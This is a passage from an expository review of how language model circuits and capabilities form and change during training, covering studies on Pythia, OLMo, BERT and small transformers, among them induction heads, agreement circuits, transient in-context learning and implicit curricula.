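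The choice of checkpoints can affect the results even more. He et al. fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B's unembedding from step 0 onward, and another to 32 checkpoints of the same unembedding from step 256 onward. Features that were strong early and then faded made up 24.1% of the first dictionary but only 0.02% of the second.

Including the earliest checkpoints changed which features the first dictionary contained, not just how much of each feature's history it covered. When He and colleagues applied the same rules to that dictionary but ignored everything before step 256, the share of early-fading features was still 25.4%. The share also varied with the dictionary's size and the strength of its sparsity penalty, ranging from 7% to 46% in Pythia-160M.

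The timing of the main change was much more stable. It fell between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of the 21 dictionaries for the three Pythia models, and between steps 1,000 and 3,200 in the other. Ge and colleagues use nearly the same kind of dictionary, so the proportions of their features that fade, persist or appear late may be just as sensitive to the settings. Their date of about step 1,000 is better supported, because Xu's attention measurements and the scrambled-text tests by Belrose and colleagues, neither of which uses a dictionary, also show major changes by then.

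## What happens to early structures as training goes on?

Some early structures last until the end of training, including the bigram subnetworks, which spread over more layers. In other cases, the model connects an early structure to a new one, moves its function to other components, or loses it. The model's predictions can stay equally good through all of these changes.

### A German detector and the phrases it switches on

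*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies how Pythia-70M handles German. One neuron in the fourth layer's MLP distinguishes German text from English. In the finished model, this neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens. It also acts on neurons in later layers, which respond only when it is active. These later neurons detect the start of a common German trigram and raise the score of the token that completes it.

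The team measured how much the model relied on the German neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text and recording how much the loss rose. They give checkpoint numbers instead of training steps. If they follow Pythia's standard list, checkpoint 10 is step 512, checkpoint 20 is step 10,000 and checkpoint 100 is step 90,000.

Around checkpoint 10, the German neuron formed and the model learned to predict nearly all the trigrams. But until checkpoint 30, disabling the neuron made almost no difference to how well it predicted them. The model then gradually came to rely on the neuron, and by the end of training, disabling it more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. On German text in general, disabling the neuron raised the loss by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100.

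Predictions of the trigrams hardly improved while this connection formed, so it is unclear why it formed. Quirke and colleagues suspect that it keeps the phrase neurons from responding to text in other languages. The token "die", for example, is an article in German and a verb in English, so a neuron for a German phrase that contains it might also respond to English text. Requiring the German neuron to be active would prevent this. The benefit would then appear mainly on text in other languages, and a test on German trigrams would miss it.

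Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams that depend strongly on the German neuron, so their results can't show how common such circuits are. The simultaneous start may not be specific to German, because it fell within Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, when the model's predictions of English were also improving rapidly.

The team found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English fairly accurately at some point in training, but most of them lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15. Disabling the neurons one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss in most cases, though this test can't show whether the model relied on many of them together.

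### Verb agreement moves to a different head

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Context Staircase*, followed a skill that models keep while the circuit behind it changes. The team tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M, with sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors". A model had to choose the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence.

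At step 512 the models still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject, so fewer than 2% of their answers counted as correct. By step 2,000, accuracy was 99% in Pythia-1B and typically 97% in Pythia-410M. By the end of training, it had fallen slightly, to 95% and 92%.

To find the components responsible, the team measured how strongly a model prefers the right verb:

gap = average of log [p(right verb) / p(wrong verb)]

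They then set a component to its average activation, which removes its information about the subject. In a second test, they gave it the activation from the matching sentence, which has "guards" instead of "guard", to see whether the component could reverse the model's choice.

necessity = (normal gap − gap with average activation) / normal gap

sufficiency = (normal gap − gap after the swap) / (normal gap − gap for the matching sentence)

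In the finished Pythia-1B, for example, one attention head in layer 14 carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The gap is normally 3.48, and it is −3.48 for the matching sentences. Setting the head to its average reduces the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Swapping its activation changes the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is 68%.

It had almost no role in agreement at step 2,000. The table shows the smaller of necessity and sufficiency for three heads in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, and the number of MLP neurons at the subject noun needed to reach 50% on both measures.

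| Step | Neurons at the subject | Last-layer head A | Last-layer head B | Layer-14 head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The neurons changed much less than the heads. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were already among the 42 from step 8,000, and 18 of those 21 were still in the final set. The job seems to have become concentrated in a core of existing neurons rather than moving to new ones.

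Many of these neurons also changed which head they worked through. To test this, Yao and colleagues altered a neuron, measured the effect on the verb, and measured it again while holding one head's contribution fixed. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons worked mainly through head A. In the middle of training they used both head A and the layer-14 head, and by the end most used the layer-14 head. This gradual change may explain why accuracy stayed high.

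The ten runs of Pythia-410M show how much of this depends on chance. In eight of them, the number of neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The most important head changed in four of these eight runs. The new head was in an earlier layer in three of the four and in a later layer in the other, so its position doesn't explain why models switch.

The other two runs are the outliers with loss spikes that van der Wal and colleagues identified. In one of them, the model could still handle agreement after the spike, but the final set of 30 neurons included none of the 12 from step 50,000. A model can therefore keep a skill even when the neurons that matter most for it have been completely replaced.

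The shrinkage is less clear under a stricter standard. When the team required 70% on both measures instead of 50%, the number of neurons in Pythia-1B rose again at the end of training. The counts also cover only neurons for the subject noun, not those that turn the information into a choice of verb.

### The same steps with different heads

A circuit can look stable or unstable depending on the level at which researchers describe it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compares two levels of description in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its main example is a task that Ge and colleagues also used, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

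The finished models do this in three steps. First, induction heads, along with duplicate-token heads in the larger models, detect that "John" has already appeared. A second group of heads passes this information to the end of the sentence and steers later heads away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Individual heads did not keep these functions throughout training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which raises the score of "Friday" after "Thursday", also lost its function. A head in the last layer took on more of that function at exactly the same time.

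To test whether the three steps remained, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads of each type at every checkpoint they tested. They then compared the effect of disabling those heads with the effect of disabling everything that could have contributed to the same step:

share = effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling all possible contributors

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the model kept using the same method after the circuit had formed. But the team derived the three steps from the model at the end of training and tested only checkpoints that already had every type of head, so the test could not detect an earlier, different method.

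The agreement results fit this description. Throughout training, some neurons process the subject's number, a few heads carry it forward, and the model uses it to choose a verb, though the leading head may change. But both tasks are simple, and all these models belong to the Pythia family. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, might show less stability.

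### Circuits that vary more from example to example

A single circuit per task also hides differences between individual examples. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, estimated a separate circuit for each of 500 examples of a task, at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Each circuit contained the 10% of attention heads and MLPs with the largest estimated effect on the answer, or about 27 of the model's 272 components. They then calculated

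reuse = average share of an example's circuit that appears in at least 95% of all the examples' circuits

With a reuse of 60%, about 16 of the 27 components would be the same for nearly every example.

Across six tasks, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage it was between 19% and 26% on the task with "John" and "Mary", and at most 19% on the others.

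For most of training, the model's accuracy was near chance on several of the tasks, including addition and school science questions. A circuit for such a task shows which components influenced a poor answer, not how the model solves the problem, so it is weak evidence that the model replaced one general circuit per task with more specialised ones. The name task is better evidence, because a larger version of its circuit, with 30% of the components, clearly mattered for accuracy from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage.

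The early overlap may also come from components that the model uses for any text. In five other models, all fully trained, Li and Subramani found that disabling the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. A component that appears in every example's circuit may therefore not be specific to the task.

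Training data can change reuse again late in training. OLMo 2's training ends with a short stage on selected data, during which the learning rate falls. In that stage, reuse fell to 7% on the name task but rose to between 30% and 33% on a multiple-choice task about colours, where accuracy rose from 38% to as much as 98%. Circuits therefore don't vary more and more on every task as training continues.

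### In-context learning that fades

An early ability can also disappear while the loss continues to fall. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled pictures, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept its label throughout training. The model could therefore either copy the label from the sequence or memorise it.

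To test for copying, the team relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each test sequence, so that memorised labels were useless. Accuracy on this test first rose well above chance and later fell back, although copying would still have solved the training task. Accuracy also rose and then fell when the team replaced the character images with groups of token embeddings from the LLaMA language models.

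Their experiments suggest that copying and memorising compete for space in the model. In models with wider vectors, copying reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. But when the training data required copying, wider vectors gave no consistent advantage, so the extra width probably helped by reducing competition. A penalty on large weights could keep copying from fading throughout training, but left little or no memorisation.

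Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) then examined what replaces copying in a two-layer model without MLPs, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and character Y always has 25. In one test, they swapped the two labels in the sequence and asked for the label of X. A model that copies the label next to X in the sequence answers 25, whereas one that relies on memory answers 24. Their model answered 25 earlier in training and 24 later.

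The later strategy still needed the context. If the correct label did not appear in the sequence, accuracy was barely above chance. The model had learned which label belongs to each character, but it used this association to find that label in the sequence and copy it.

The model's later strategy reused half of its earlier circuit. At first, the model used an ordinary induction circuit, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own position instead, while the second-layer heads still selected a label and copied it.

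To check this, the team put the final second layer into each earlier checkpoint. In checkpoints from after the initial circuit had formed, this barely changed the model's behaviour. When they instead fixed the embedding and first layer as they were at a particular checkpoint, the model's strategy stopped changing. The switch therefore came from the first layer, even though the complete induction circuit had disappeared.

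Neither study trained a language model on ordinary text. Singh and colleagues found that copying faded more slowly when there were many different characters or when some were moderately more common than others. Natural text has many words and uneven word frequencies, which may be why nobody had reported such fading in large language models at the time.

### From copying tokens to recognising a task

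Language models show a related change, but without losing ability. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. For example, if a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, their output could represent "give the capital".

To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts:

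score = p(correct answer with the replaced output) − p(correct answer without it)

A high score means that the head can supply information about the task that the prompt no longer provides.

In all seven Pythia models studied, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had been strong induction heads earlier. Their induction scores gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

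Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in 12 fully trained models and tested them on prompts with ten examples of a task. Accuracy fell sharply when they disabled function-vector heads, even when they left the strongest induction heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also function-vector heads lowered accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads.

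Induction heads remained useful, however. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By this measure, disabling induction heads harmed in-context learning more than disabling function-vector heads did in most of the larger models. The replacement therefore applies to learning a task from examples, not to every use of earlier text.

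Induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. But function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter for accuracy, which is hard to explain if the ability depends on combining the two mechanisms.

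### Did the later circuits need the earlier ones?

An early circuit can be called a foundation in the weak sense that a later circuit still uses it, or in the strong sense that the later circuit could not have formed without it. Several of these studies support the weak sense for parts of a circuit. The German neuron, the core of the agreement neurons and the second-layer heads in the picture task all stayed in use after other parts of the model had changed. The last-layer head that first carried agreement fell out of use, so researchers who study the circuit that first produces a skill may learn little about which components produce it later.

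To test the stronger meaning, researchers must stop the early circuit from forming and check whether the later one still develops. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training, but they did not run this experiment. Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early set of agreement neurons serves as a scaffold for the smaller final set, which is also untested.

In small models, a structure that forms early isn't always necessary for those that form later. The transformers of Edelman and colleagues learned faster when counting single tokens didn't help predict the next one. In the two-layer model of Singh and colleagues, the early structure even seems to depend on the later one. In-context learning could not emerge quickly without the slow development of the strategy that eventually replaced it. Both strategies use the same second layer, so learning one helps the other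 until they start to compete.

The first layer's MLP may be more likely to serve as a lasting foundation than any circuit for a single task. It holds the largest share of the bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B. In the same model, Yao and colleagues found that setting this MLP to its average activation at the subject noun raised the loss on the verb by about 0.82 nats, while doing the same to the sixth layer's MLP had almost no effect. They suspect that the first MLP creates the information about grammatical number that later neurons pass on. But different weights in an MLP can do different jobs, so these results don't show that subject-verb agreement relies on the weights that predict token pairs.

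## What does the order tell us about how capabilities develop?

Models could learn skills in the same order every time without the later skills building on the earlier ones. Even if later skills do build on earlier ones, measurements from early in training may not be enough to predict or change what a model learns next. Of these claims, a consistent order is the easiest to test, and control over later learning is the hardest.

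### The same order in ten models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that language models follow an "implicit curriculum", a stable order in which they learn complex skills after the simpler skills those combine. It tests this with 91 short tasks, of which 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple tasks together, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly.

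The ten models come from four families (Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360) and have 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each, all from within the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a threshold, usually 80%.

They then ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Over all 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and easy questions about pronouns came early, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, then word endings, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last, if at all. Since the checkpoints are billions of tokens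 apart, nearly all of this learning happens after induction heads have formed.

The agreement depends on what counts as having learned a task. The table shows the correlations under five definitions. The second row covers all 45 pairs, and the others cover 36.

| A model has learned a task when its accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
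| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The team suspects that thresholds based on a model's own best score are misleading for weak models. A model that never gets above 10% on a task passes such a threshold at 8%, even though it can't usefully do the task.

Fixed thresholds also have a weakness. Suppose every model has one general ability that grows during training, and every task has a fixed difficulty. All models would then pass the 80% threshold in order of task difficulty, and the rank correlation between models would be 1, even though no skill depended on any other. Tasks that a model never learns also tie for last place in its ranking, so failing the same tasks raises the correlation between two models without showing when either learns anything. The high correlations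 therefore show that the same tasks are hard for models trained on different data, but they are weaker evidence that skills develop through the same steps.

### Do composite skills wait for their parts?

In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3.

This counting method favours the hypothesis. Ties count as support, and they are likely when checkpoints are so far apart. Also, 14 of the 38 composite tasks involve reversing a word, and the models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. A task that never emerges can't contradict the hypothesis by emerging too early, so including these tasks would raise the count without showing how skills combine.

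Some delay is also expected because an error in either component makes the composite answer wrong. If a model forms "running" correctly 90% of the time and capitalises correctly 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only about 77% of the time, so it passes the 80% threshold on each component but not on the composite task. We would expect a delay if the model combines the two skills, but also if it learns the composite task as a separate, harder skill.

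All three cases in which the composite came before both components involve finding a first letter. The separate test of that skill may require more than the composite tasks do, because the test's example input is a whole sentence, while the composite tasks use single words.

### Filling in a missing learning curve

The same team asked whether a model's internal vectors contain information about when it learns a task. For each task, they averaged the vectors at the end of prompts that the model had answered correctly. They then left out one composite task at a time and estimated its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks:

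estimated accuracy at step t = Σ (weight of task j) · (accuracy on task j at step t)

The weights depend on how similar the tasks' vectors are and stay the same at every step.

The average R² across 26 composite tasks was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. OLMo 2 7B's estimated curve was almost exactly right for translating a French word into English capitals, but R² was only 0.51 for translating an English word into French capitals.

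R² here is a squared correlation, so it measures how well the estimated curve matches the shape of the actual curve, but not its height. An estimate with the right shape and half the height would still have an R² of 1. In Pythia 410M, R² was 0.68 although the estimates were off by an average of 20 percentage points. In OLMo 2 7B, the average error was 7 points.

Using only simple tasks to make the estimates raised the error by about 14 points on average, while R² fell much less and even rose in two models. The estimated curves thus had roughly the right shape but the wrong height. Composite tasks seem to share a difficulty that their components lack, perhaps the need to carry out several steps in succession.

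To reconstruct the missing task's curve, this method needs the model's accuracy on other tasks at the same step and a vector for that task, which comes from prompts the model can already answer. It could save developers from testing every skill at every checkpoint, but it can't predict at step 10,000 what a model will be able to do at step 100,000.

### What stays the same between runs

Van der Wal and colleagues used their repeated Pythia runs to test how much a model's development depends on chance. They trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, names and sentiment, and tracked the probes' accuracy as the models trained. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. Most of the information began to appear around step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000.

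Individual answers were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that the models all started with the same wrong default answers, so the early peak probably doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same things.

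Runs can reach similar average scores at similar times while getting different questions right. A stable order of broad skills doesn't imply a stable order of individual facts or examples. The models studied are all small, so the amount of variation between runs could differ in larger models.

### Sudden changes behind a smooth loss curve

Average loss is a poor guide to which skills a model has. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained 254-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data, then gave them new random embeddings and trained them on about 100 billion tokens of English. One model was first trained on logical derivations and another on formal languages based on nested brackets. Both ended with a perplexity of 11.07, meaning they were as uncertain about the next token as if they were guessing evenly among about 11 tokens. But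 on 17 of the implicit-curriculum tasks, the logic model averaged 87.4% and the bracket model 80.3%.

The logic model also needed 36 billion fewer tokens of English to reach an average of 80% than a model with no such preparation. So the amount of English text does not by itself determine when a model acquires skills. However, Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only once and kept only tasks on which at least one of the specially prepared models had reached 80%, which may favour those models.

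Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for skills that a model acquires suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. They split the loss in two ways. First they followed each example separately, and then they divided each example's change in loss among different directions in which the weights moved:

change in loss on one example ≈ Σ [(slope along direction b) · (movement along b) + curvature term for b]

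The directions, collected from successive checkpoints, are those in which the loss has the sharpest curvature. If a training step lowers the loss on a token by 0.3 nats, the method might attribute a fall of 0.5 to one direction and a rise of 0.2 to another. Adding up these contributions over training gives a curve for each example in each direction. The researchers then grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

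In one experiment, a three-layer transformer learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed the positions of the digits, but not the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column. At most 51% of the examples in any group involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction in parameter space before grouping raised the share in the best group to 97%. In 36% of the new groups, the sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

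In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, some groups matched grammatical patterns. One contained "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause, and another contained phrases that rename a noun, such as "the capital" in "Paris, the capital". Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking noun phrases, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way, so learning one pattern can temporarily make a model worse at another.

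A sudden change along one direction need not mean a sudden change in what the model can do, because movement in other directions can cancel it. The ordinary loss on the same examples often stayed smooth. The method dates a breakthrough to the point where the curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. Before grouping the examples, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed directions that did not lower the average loss. For each direction, they also removed the examples whose loss rose along it, about half of the tokens in the English model. The results show that a smooth average can hide distinct learning events, but not that all learning happens this way. The method needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so the researchers used it only on small models.

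### Delaying a structure to see what depends on it

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) stopped an early structure from forming to see whether a later skill still developed. They used BERT, an older transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads link grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect "nests" with "ugly" and another might connect "nests" with "builds".

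In normal training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly at around step 20,000, and the loss fell steeply until about step 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test that Choshen and colleagues also used, rose sharply soon after the attention pattern formed. Across random seeds, however, runs with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. This suggests that grammar does not depend on syntactic attention, although the order suggested that it did.

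Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

training loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results at step 100,000, averaged over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
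| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training reduced grammatical accuracy and kept it from rising suddenly. This is stronger evidence than removing features from a finished model, such as those that Ge and colleagues had linked to verb agreement.

Still, the penalty may have done more than prevent a grammatical structure from forming. Grammatically linked words are often informative for other reasons, and a model that can't attend to them freely will predict worse in general. Performance also fell on a range of other language tasks. The models' 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had found other ways to handle some of the grammar.

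The brief early penalty is harder to reconcile with the idea that each stage prepares the next. Models whose syntactic attention was suppressed for 3,000 steps later had a slightly lower loss than normal models, although the difference was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which produces its own drop in loss at around step 6,000 when syntactic attention is suppressed. Models turned out worst when the penalty ended during that drop. When it ended much later, syntactic attention never rose suddenly as it usually does. An early structure can thus help with one skill while delaying another, and the effect of an intervention depends heavily on its timing.

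### Features that don't help with the next token

Most explanations of the order assume that a model learns whatever best improves its next prediction. That works well for token pairs but not for every feature. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied features that an ideal model would not need for the immediate next token, and traced where their training signal comes from. For a feature at a given position and layer, they split the signal into three parts:

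total signal = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from the loss on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from the loss on later tokens, whose attention heads read the feature. The shared part does not pass through the feature at this position. It still matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can also appear at others where it isn't.

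In one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks, a sequence starts with random tokens and then continues with whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the random part. During the random part, recording that the previous token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the next token, which is random. But the model needs this record later, much as an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head. When they blocked the pre-cached signal during training, two-layer transformers could not learn the task.

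They found the same distinction in a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. For squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts were positive, and probes could still read the state of the squares better than chance. Squares that did affect the next move were easier to read. This explains why such a model can represent the board usefully but unevenly.

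In small models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached signal raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. But probes detected parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with and without that signal, so simple grammar seems to develop mainly through the direct signal. The pre-cached signal mattered more for a feature that records how far into the story a token is, and it began to influence that feature only partway through training.

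For a large model, Gemma 2 2B, the researchers could not repeat the training. They instead removed each feature at one position and compared its effects on later predictions:

ratio = total effect on later predictions / effect on the next prediction

Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code and other formal text than features in between. The ratio describes the finished model, so it can't show how these features arose. Features with high ratios contributed less than others to a linear predictor of tokens a few places ahead, so a high ratio doesn't mean that the model is planning its next words.

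All three parts of the signal come from next-token losses, so these results are consistent with the view that training favours whatever lowers the loss. But they also show that a feature can be valuable because it helps with predictions much later in the text. A theory that ranks features only by how well they predict the token right after them would misplace some or miss them.

### Prediction, intervention and design

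Biderman and colleagues propose judging theories of training by what they let people do. The easiest test is to predict a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins. A harder one is to notice that training is going wrong and redirect it in time. The hardest is to choose a model's properties in advance and design a training procedure that reliably produces them.

Developers can predict the final loss fairly well from a model's size and training budget, but other properties are harder to predict. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. In the two unstable 410-million-parameter runs, the sequence of states became unusual long before test scores fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict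 final performance reliably, and stopping a run that late would save little computation.

A good prediction wouldn't explain training either. Biderman and colleagues point out that someone could fit a curve to past runs without knowing what causes its shape. The estimated learning curves for composite tasks, for example, show that related tasks improve together, but not which change in the weights makes a task possible.

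Intervening in training requires knowing what to change and when. The BERT experiments come closest to this, because the researchers changed a specific structure and measured the effect on a later skill. They also show the risk, since the same penalty could help or harm depending on when it ended. Biderman and colleagues suggest practical uses, such as changing the training data when a model starts to memorise sensitive text. They cite evidence that a large model's intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are.

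Design also requires choosing a target that is stable from one run to the next. The function that a group of components performs would be a better target than a particular attention head, because the main head for a skill can change during training. Even when the target is a simple property of the output, a suitable training method may not exist. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession in the proportions given by employment statistics. Matching the training images to those statistics is not enough, and no current training method produces the intended proportions.
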